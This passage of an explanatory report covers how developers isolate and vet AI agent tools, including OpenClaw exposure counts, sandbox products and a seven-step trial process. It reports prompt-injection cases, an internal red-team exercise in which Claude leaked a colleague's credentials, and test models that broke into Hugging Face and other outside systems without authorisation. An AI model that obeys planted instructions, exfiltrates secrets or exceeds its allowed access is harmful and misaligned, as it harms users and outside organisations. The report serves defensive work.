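Renting a server also introduces a risk that is mostly absent on a laptop at home. Users control OpenClaw through a web page, which on an ordinary installation accepts connections only from the same computer. People who rent a server want to open that page from elsewhere, and they can do so safely through a private network or an encrypted tunnel. But Cruz found that many users opened it to the whole internet because that was easier, and that some switched off protections that got in their way.

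Containers can create the same problem. OpenClaw's *Security*, from October 2026, explains that the project's container images, unlike ordinary installations, accept outside connections by default, and tells users to use authentication with this setting. The default has a practical reason, since a program that listened only inside its own container would be unreachable even from the laptop running it. But a user who picks a container to protect her laptop starts with a setting that needs more care.

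Several organisations counted the OpenClaw installations they could find from outside. Modat, a security company, started with 1,487 hosts announcing the software's presence and checked how many had a control page that anyone could open. Censys searched for the control page's title, and Cruz scanned the whole internet daily on the network port that OpenClaw uses by default. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 instances in the first 24 hours of scanning. SecurityScorecard (2026) also lists press coverage, including a 9 February headline that gives a count of more than 135,000. For *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, CyberDesserts (2026) ran a new search of Censys' data at the end of March.

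| Source | Date in 2026 | Instances | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modat | 28 January | 88 | Open control pages among 1,487 hosts announcing the software |
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Page titles with either of the two older names |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Distinct instances across daily scans of one port |
| SecurityScorecard | Early February | Over 40,000 | First 24 hours of its own scanning |
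| SecurityScorecard | 9 February | Over 135,000 | Later count from the same company |
| CyberDesserts | 31 March | 63,070 | Censys' identification of the software, with recent scans only |

These numbers don't form a trend. Censys searched for the names Clawdbot and Moltbot the day after the project became OpenClaw, so it may have missed the newest installations. Cruz's total includes servers that were online for a single day. An instance isn't necessarily a separate computer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard's first 40,214 instances were at 28,663 internet addresses.

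CyberDesserts, a security blog, concludes that exposure fell by about 53% between February and the end of March, and suggests that the warnings worked. However, it compares SecurityScorecard's count for February with Censys' count for late March. Censys' own counts almost tripled between January and late March, although the search terms had changed. Neither comparison is good enough to show whether users became more careful. *ASTELD* repeats a figure of about 500,000 for late March, roughly eight times what CyberDesserts found. That figure deserves little weight without an explanation of how it was calculated.

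Censys found that most of the reachable control pages still required a token, a kind of password. This gave less protection than it might have, because OpenClaw accepted a single-letter token when Cruz tested it, and versions before the final renaming could run without authentication. SecurityScorecard judged that 35.4% of the installations it observed had flaws that could let an attacker run commands.

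An attacker's gain depends on what the owner had connected. On an otherwise empty server with new accounts, the attacker might get little more than some computing power and the owner's paid key for the language model. CyberDesserts found databases on thousands of the same machines, but couldn't tell whether they held real data or were empty tests. In either case, the owner's laptop might be perfectly safe, but the rented server couldn't guarantee anything beyond that.

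### What institutions advised

In February 2026 Microsoft told organisations to treat OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and not to run it on a standard personal or company workstation. It suggested that most should perhaps not deploy it at all. It told those that needed to evaluate it to use a dedicated virtual machine or a separate physical computer, with accounts created for the agent and no sensitive data.

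Requiring new accounts matters as much as requiring a separate machine, because it addresses the mailbox problem. Microsoft also recommended reinstalling the agent regularly. A hostile skill or message can change the agent's saved instructions, and the agent may keep following the changed instructions after the user deletes the skill. A developer who tests several skills in a row on the same Mac mini could therefore blame one skill for the effects of an earlier one.

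Microsoft says in its post that people install skills because the field moves quickly and because "low-friction installation encourages experimentation". It doesn't cite sandboxes as a reason. If this explanation is right, OpenClaw users would have accumulated unvetted skills with or without isolation.

Thoughtworks restricted OpenClaw on the systems it manages. Its article, also from February, states that the opinions are the author's own. He doubts that such a ban can last if these agents prove as productive as their advocates claim. People often asked him whether they could just put the agent in a sandbox. He answers that there is "no magic sandbox" that removes the trade-off, because a sandbox only defines what the agent may and may not reach.

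He still recommends isolating experiments on a cloud virtual machine, a separate computer or at least a separate user account, with a strict network allowlist. He also mentions Gondolin, a tool that runs a small virtual machine and keeps the real keys outside it. He argues that a sandbox makes experiments safe but is not enough once an agent does useful work, because that requires real permissions. Companies therefore also have to watch what the agent does and intervene. He concedes that the tools for this were immature, and advises against connecting such agents to sensitive data until the tools improve.

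This is probably too pessimistic about limited permissions, since an agent that can read a calendar but not send anything is useful and can't leak much. But it describes OpenClaw well, because people were attracted to an assistant with access to everything.

According to CyberDesserts, Chinese authorities went further on 11 March, barring state-run enterprises and government agencies from installing OpenClaw on office devices and telling bank employees to declare the copies they already had. At about the same time, local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were subsidising companies that built on OpenClaw. About half the installations CyberDesserts found at the end of March were on the servers of three Chinese cloud companies.

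### Isolated versions

NVIDIA announced NemoClaw at its GTC conference in March 2026. It adds a sandbox, enforced policies and egress control around OpenClaw, rather than relying on fixes for individual flaws. flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw Threat*, a hostile blog post, quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, telling the audience that every company in the world needed "an OpenClaw strategy". NVIDIA was plainly offering isolation as a way for companies to adopt the agent. In tests by Niu and colleagues, however, attacks succeeded almost as often on NemoClaw as on OpenClaw, which casts doubt on whether it isolates the agent enough.

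Users can also connect OpenClaw to NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs the agent's tools in a managed sandbox elsewhere. By July, OpenClaw's documentation listed OpenShell as one of three places where sandboxed tools could run, along with a local Docker container and any computer the user can log in to remotely. In OpenShell's default mode, OpenClaw copies the user's workspace into the sandbox before running a command and copies it back afterwards. This is convenient, but a file altered by a hostile skill is copied back too, and could do harm if something on the laptop later runs it. A second mode leaves the files in the sandbox.

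Other developers built isolation in from the start. NanoClaw, for instance, is an alternative to OpenClaw that runs its agents in containers. By May, three months after warning others about OpenClaw, Microsoft was internally testing its own program based on it.

### Whether isolation came before adoption

Many people were using OpenClaw before packaged isolation was available for it. Censys counted more than 21,000 reachable installations by 31 January, weeks before NVIDIA's product or Microsoft's instructions for safe evaluation appeared, so the first users can't have been responding to either. OpenClaw's own sandbox was available early, but it was optional and took extra work to set up.

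The effect of improvised isolation is harder to judge. Cheap servers and spare computers were available throughout, and some people must have tried OpenClaw only because they could keep it off their laptops, as the cost claim predicts. But these machines also kept the agent running, and nobody knows how many of their owners would have used a laptop if they had no alternative. To find out, a researcher would have to ask early users why they chose a separate machine and what they connected to it in the following weeks.

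Isolation probably mattered more to companies. Microsoft advised them to evaluate OpenClaw only in isolation, so a security team that followed this advice would approve a trial in a virtual machine but not on a laptop. NemoClaw could have had the same effect on a larger scale, but the only evidence for this is the order of events, and companies under pressure to keep up with competitors might have relaxed their bans anyway.

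The project kept making OpenClaw easier to install. Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, has a guided setup that first searches the computer for AI accounts the user is already signed in to, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026). It also blocks any network installation that would leave OpenClaw reachable without authentication, which should prevent exposures like some of the worst in January. Several people can now share a session, though the developers warn that the controls on what each person may do are not a security boundary.

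The search for existing accounts saves the most effort on a computer the user already works on, because a new Mac mini or rented server has no accounts to find. Version 2.0 therefore makes the unprotected setup a little easier relative to the isolated one. Someone who took the quickest route in September 2026 would have ended up with OpenClaw on her everyday computer, with its sandbox still off and permission to run commands without asking her.

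## Where containment failed, and the checks before regular use

A sandbox would have protected many of the OpenClaw users who left it off, but people who isolate their agents can still lose data. In its May 2026 article on containment, Anthropic describes four risks that it missed in its own products. None of them involved a break in the virtual machine, the kernel's limits or any other underlying isolation. A developer whose sandbox works could therefore have the same problems when she tries a stranger's tool.

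### Four risks that Anthropic missed

Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several vulnerabilities in the program. In three of them, code ran before the user had answered, because Claude Code acted on settings that came with the project, which a stranger could have written. Anthropic fixed this by making the program wait for the user's answer before it reads those settings. It advises anyone building a similar product to treat opening a project like a request from the internet. The developer's trial of a new tool begins when any program on her laptop opens the tool's files, even if she hasn't run the tool yet, so she should start the sandbox first and download the tool into it.

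The leak from Cowork through an approved address went to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work. Hostile instructions in a file led the agent to upload the user's other files to somebody else's Anthropic account. The proxy now allows only requests that carry the session's own token. Anthropic had to put this check on the user's computer because its servers couldn't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. The operator of an approved service may therefore be unable to stop such a leak. If the developer lets a tool use a cloud storage company, she needs to know which company it will contact and whose account it will use.

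In February 2026, during a planned internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a harmful instruction. The request looked like ordinary teamwork and the prompt read like a routine task, but one of its steps sent the colleague's cloud credentials outside the company. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repeat runs. Safeguards in the model look for actions the user didn't ask for, and here the user had asked. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. It concludes that only limits on files and network destinations would have worked. (When staff then discussed the prompt in the company's chat, someone pointed out that some of their agents read the chat too.)

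This could easily happen with an unknown tool, because many tools come with setup instructions that people paste into their agents. Most of the malicious skills researchers recovered from ClawHub relied on such instructions. The developer should give setup instructions only to an agent inside the sandbox, even if they look harmless.

The fourth problem was the loss of live monitoring inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can now export event logs, but these only partly make up for the loss, because if hostile text leads an agent to leak data, the log records only a successful, authorised call. Anthropic advises other builders to plan early for discussing this loss with security teams. During a trial, the developer can record network traffic at a proxy outside the sandbox to keep some of the visibility that a stronger boundary could take away.

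### Costs to people outside the test

In 2026 some tests of AI agents harmed outside organisations that had never agreed to take part. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for their skill at cyberattacks reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) says that the models also used four accounts on four other services. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 communicating agents had joined the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials, bring in outside forensic specialists and report the intrusion to law enforcement. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test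 runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further case in August, in which one of its models took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. These tests asked models to attack computers and ran without the usual safeguards against misuse, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary trial would harm outsiders.

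### What a clean trial proves

Suppose the developer's own trial goes well. For a week the MCP server answers questions about invented customers and contacts only the addresses she expected. She now has good evidence that it does its job and a fair idea of what access it needs, but much weaker evidence that it is safe.

A harmful tool may pass sandbox tests because it misbehaves only occasionally. If a hostile server misbehaved at random in one run out of a hundred, a developer would have a 90% chance of seeing ten clean runs in a row. She would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If it misbehaved only when given something missing from her invented test records, such as a working payment card number, those tests would never catch it.

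An agent may also change its behaviour when it is being evaluated, warns *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. If the developer's agent is obviously handling made-up customers when it refuses a suspicious request from the server, she can't be sure it would refuse the same request during real work.

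The agencies also point out that an agent chooses between tools partly by reading their descriptions, and favors those with persuasive descriptions. A trial with one server can't reveal this effect, because the agent has nothing else to choose. Once the developer adds the server to her usual setup, the agent may start sending it requests that used to go to tools she trusts.

A server whose code is safe can still pass on hostile text, such as a project description that a GitHub connector loads. The developer could put a hostile sentence in one of her invented records to see whether the agent obeys, but she would learn little from a single refusal. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted. A trial usually resembles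 the single attempt, but an attacker gets many more chances against an agent that reads customers' messages every day.

Hostile text can also outlast the trial, as Microsoft warned about OpenClaw's saved instructions. If the developer keeps the trial's workspace and the agent's notes and memories for regular use, she may also keep a hidden instruction.

Finally, her result applies only to the server as it was that week. The publisher of a remote server can change it at any time, and a local server can change when she updates it. The agencies describe an imaginary company that gives a purchasing agent broad access and reviews the agent's permissions only at deployment. Later, an attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can then alter contracts and approve payments with the agent's authority. The tool could have passed any trial the company ran at the start.

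### Seven steps from trial to regular use

Anthropic and the six agencies have published advice on parts of the move from trial to regular use. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group at the chip company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, has also done so in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. The developer can combine their advice into seven steps, with the quickest first so that most tools drop out before she has spent much time on them.

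She starts with a trial on fake data, as Anthropic recommends for any connector from outside its own directory. NVIDIA's team considers three limits mandatory, based on its own experience of attacks. The sandbox should block network access except to known destinations, writing outside the working folder, and changes to the agent's configuration files wherever they are. Users can't approve exceptions to the last rule, so they have to edit those files themselves. The team also recommends running everything the agent starts inside the sandbox, including MCP servers and skills, which would close the gap in Claude Code's built-in sandbox.

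The developer should then test the sandbox itself, for instance by having a harmless program inside it try to open a forbidden file and contact a forbidden address. After the July incidents, Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that the agent has no internet access may be false. The developer could also leave some realistic but worthless keys among the invented records so that a tool designed to steal keys has something to steal, as researchers did when they tested skills from public registries.

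During the trial she keeps a record of the files the server opens and the destinations it contacts. TechInformed reports that the six agencies recommend human-readable logs of tool use. The sandbox and its proxy are better sources for this record than the server or the protocol, since the server can't edit their logs. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists limited audit logging among the weaknesses that the US National Security Agency found in MCP implementations. She shouldn't simply permit everything in the record. If a database server opened her browser's settings, she needs to find out why before she allows it to do so again.

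The third step is to check the code and the publisher. Anthropic mentions reading the source and verifying signatures, which are cryptographic marks showing who released a file. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, the Australian Signals Directorate also wants organisations to validate a tool's dependencies, the other packages it needs. The record shortens this work because she can start with the parts of the code that open files or connect to the network. She can't read a remote server's code, so her decision has to depend much more on who runs the server and what data it will receive.

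If the code looks acceptable, she pins the version so that she keeps using the one she tested. This doesn't automatically pin the tool's dependencies, and a tool that fetches the newest copy of each one can change while its own version number stays the same. The agencies recommend a software bill of materials, a detailed inventory of a program's components, which would let her see such changes. After pinning a version, she also stops receiving security fixes until she chooses to update. She usually can't pin the version of a remote server, which is a good reason to give it less access than a local one.

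The server then needs real credentials, which should grant only the access it requires. The agencies describe a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. They also warn against keys that never change or that several agents share. NVIDIA's team recommends supplying secrets from outside the sandbox so that the agent never holds them. The developer could create a database account for this server alone that can read cancellation dates but can't see names or change anything. A separate account also lets her cut off the server without locking herself out, and Anthropic designed Cowork's session tokens the same way.

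Next she widens the server's access in stages. Security On Screen's *NSA joins the ASD's ACSC and others to release guidance* reports that the agencies recommend deploying agents incrementally. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that agents' autonomy should increase only as confidence grows and assurance measures mature. The developer might begin with a copy of a hundred real records, move on to read-only access to the live database, and decide separately whether to let the server change records. Ziv Karliner, the chief executive of the security company Pillar Security, gives a similar example in SC Media. An agent that reconciles invoices may read financial records and propose corrections, but it needs separate authorisation to change a supplier's bank details.

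NVIDIA's team wants a person to approve each action outside the normal limits, rather than letting one approval cover many later actions. To limit approval fatigue, it would reduce the number of requests by letting the agent freely use most of its working folder. It would also have the company ban access to critical files in a way that no employee can override. The bans are probably the most important of these measures, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command.

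The agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which means stopping earlier in this sequence than many companies will want to. On a strict reading, the developer could never promote a server that reads full customer records, however well she had checked it. Removing names and contact details from what the server can read might bring her task within the advice, and would also reduce the damage from anything she had missed.

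The last step, renewed review, continues for as long as the developer uses the server. Karliner recommends repeating the relevant tests whenever the model, tools, integrations or permissions change materially. The model matters because the success of attacks in tests by Niu and colleagues depended heavily on it. The developer could therefore make her setup less safe by switching models, even if the server stayed the same. The agencies also want software to check permissions each time an agent uses a tool, because an attacker can exploit an approval that was correct only when the agent started. NVIDIA's team also recommends clearing out long-lived sandboxes, which otherwise accumulate code and secrets.

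These steps are still an incomplete defence. According to the NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), traditional controls such as authentication and input checks are necessary for MCP but don't adequately address the new risks. Developers should keep the narrow credentials and network limits in place once regular use begins, because these determine how much harm a later hostile message can do.

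### Scoring a sandbox layer by layer

The sequence depends on the quality of the sandbox in the first step, which buyers have trouble judging from product descriptions. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a project published in March 2026, proposes a way to score it. The chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, describes the project in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*. The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers: separation from the host, limits on computing resources, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logs. It scores each layer's strength from 0 to 4.

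| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | The agent can contact any address |
| 1 | The program can ignore the rule | A setting that asks programs to use a proxy |
| 2 | Software outside the program's control enforces the rule, but an operator can change it | A proxy that all traffic has to pass through |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the rule and nobody can undo it while the program runs | Landlock |
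| 4 | The protected thing isn't in the sandbox | A virtual machine without a network device |

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely the user can adjust each layer. According to georgebuilds' *agent sandbox taxonomy*, an on-off switch earns 1, a list of allowed or blocked items earns 2, and separate policies for each resource earn 3. Together the scores form a "fingerprint" that buyers can use to compare products. The project has scored 26 products.

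Separate scores for each layer are more useful than a single grade. A product with an excellent virtual machine and an open network would score high on one layer and low on another, and a developer who cares about data theft would know which to look at. The taxonomy also has rules for particular threats. For example, data theft counts as addressed only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2.

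That rule would probably have passed Cowork before its leak. Cowork's limits on files, network and credentials all seem to deserve at least a 2 for strength, yet the files left through an address on the approved list. Strength measures how hard a limit is to get around, and the network limit allowed too much. A threshold for the second score might have caught the problem, since a list of addresses is coarser than a policy for each function at an address.

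Few products score well in every layer, so the project advises combining several and taking the highest score in each. This is sensible if one boundary surrounds another, because an attacker then has to get through both. The combined score is misleading if the products cover different programs. Suppose one product confines the agent's shell commands with a network score of 3, while another runs the MCP server with a network score of 1. The combination would score 3, but the unknown server would still have only the protection that scored 1. For a trial, the developer should score only the boundaries that surround the tool she is testing.

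The executive from Coder points out two other gaps. No layer covers what happens after containment fails, such as shutting down the agent or replacing stolen credentials. The score for logs also doesn't measure how quickly a warning reaches a person. He tried to score the environment from OpenAI's July incident and mostly couldn't, because the public statements left out too much.

The scores also need checking. The project's team inferred nearly all of them from documentation, and a sandbox on a real computer can be weaker than its documentation suggests, or missing, as could happen with GitLab's agents. The project supplies a program that tests a running sandbox against its claimed scores. The developer would learn more from running this program on her own laptop than from comparing published fingerprints, although a pass would cover only the attempts the program makes.

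### Whether the checks undo the savings

Sandboxes still make tools easy to try, even with seven steps and a scoring system, because the developer doesn't have to complete every step before her first run. She has to run and record a trial for every tool, but the tools she rejects never need a code review, a credential or a renewed check.

The objection is stronger for the tools she keeps, because they need repeated review for as long as they are in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team promotes twenty tools a year and spends an hour checking each one. It then reviews every tool in use four times a year, for twenty minutes each time. The initial checks take twenty hours a year, but after three years the team has sixty tools, and the repeated reviews take eighty hours a year. A sandbox that leads the team to find more useful tools also adds to this work, and a busy team will be tempted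 to skip the reviews.

A company can considerably reduce the work of checking tools. The six agencies recommend trusted registries and lists of approved tools, which let one person's check serve everyone who wants the same tool. If fifty colleagues use the database server, an hour-long check takes up about a minute per person. The team can also retire tools it no longer uses, and review the others when something changes instead of every three months. If a tool is still useful inside its sandbox, leaving it there saves most of the work.

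Karliner defends the cost by pointing to how expensive failure can be. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reported large engineering costs and research delays, and moved staff to security work. Karliner concedes that nobody knows what preventing the incident would have cost, and his company sells this kind of protection. A research laboratory that tests its models' hacking skills also has far more to lose than someone trying a free database connector.

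For her, the answer depends on what share of tools are harmful and how large the losses could be. In the earlier model, the $50 check pays for itself if more than about 0.3% of the tools are harmful. Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed that 0.16% of the tools in two registries were harmful. At that rate, the check would prevent only about $26 of losses per tool, so she would do better to skip it. At the 1.9% that Snyk's researchers confirmed on ClawHub, it would prevent about $300. If the tool could leak customer records and cost her employer and its customers $200,000, instead of the model's $20,000, the check would prevent about $256 of losses even at the 0.16% rate. She could reasonably skip the code review for a well-known tool that only reads public weather data, but she should do it for the database server.
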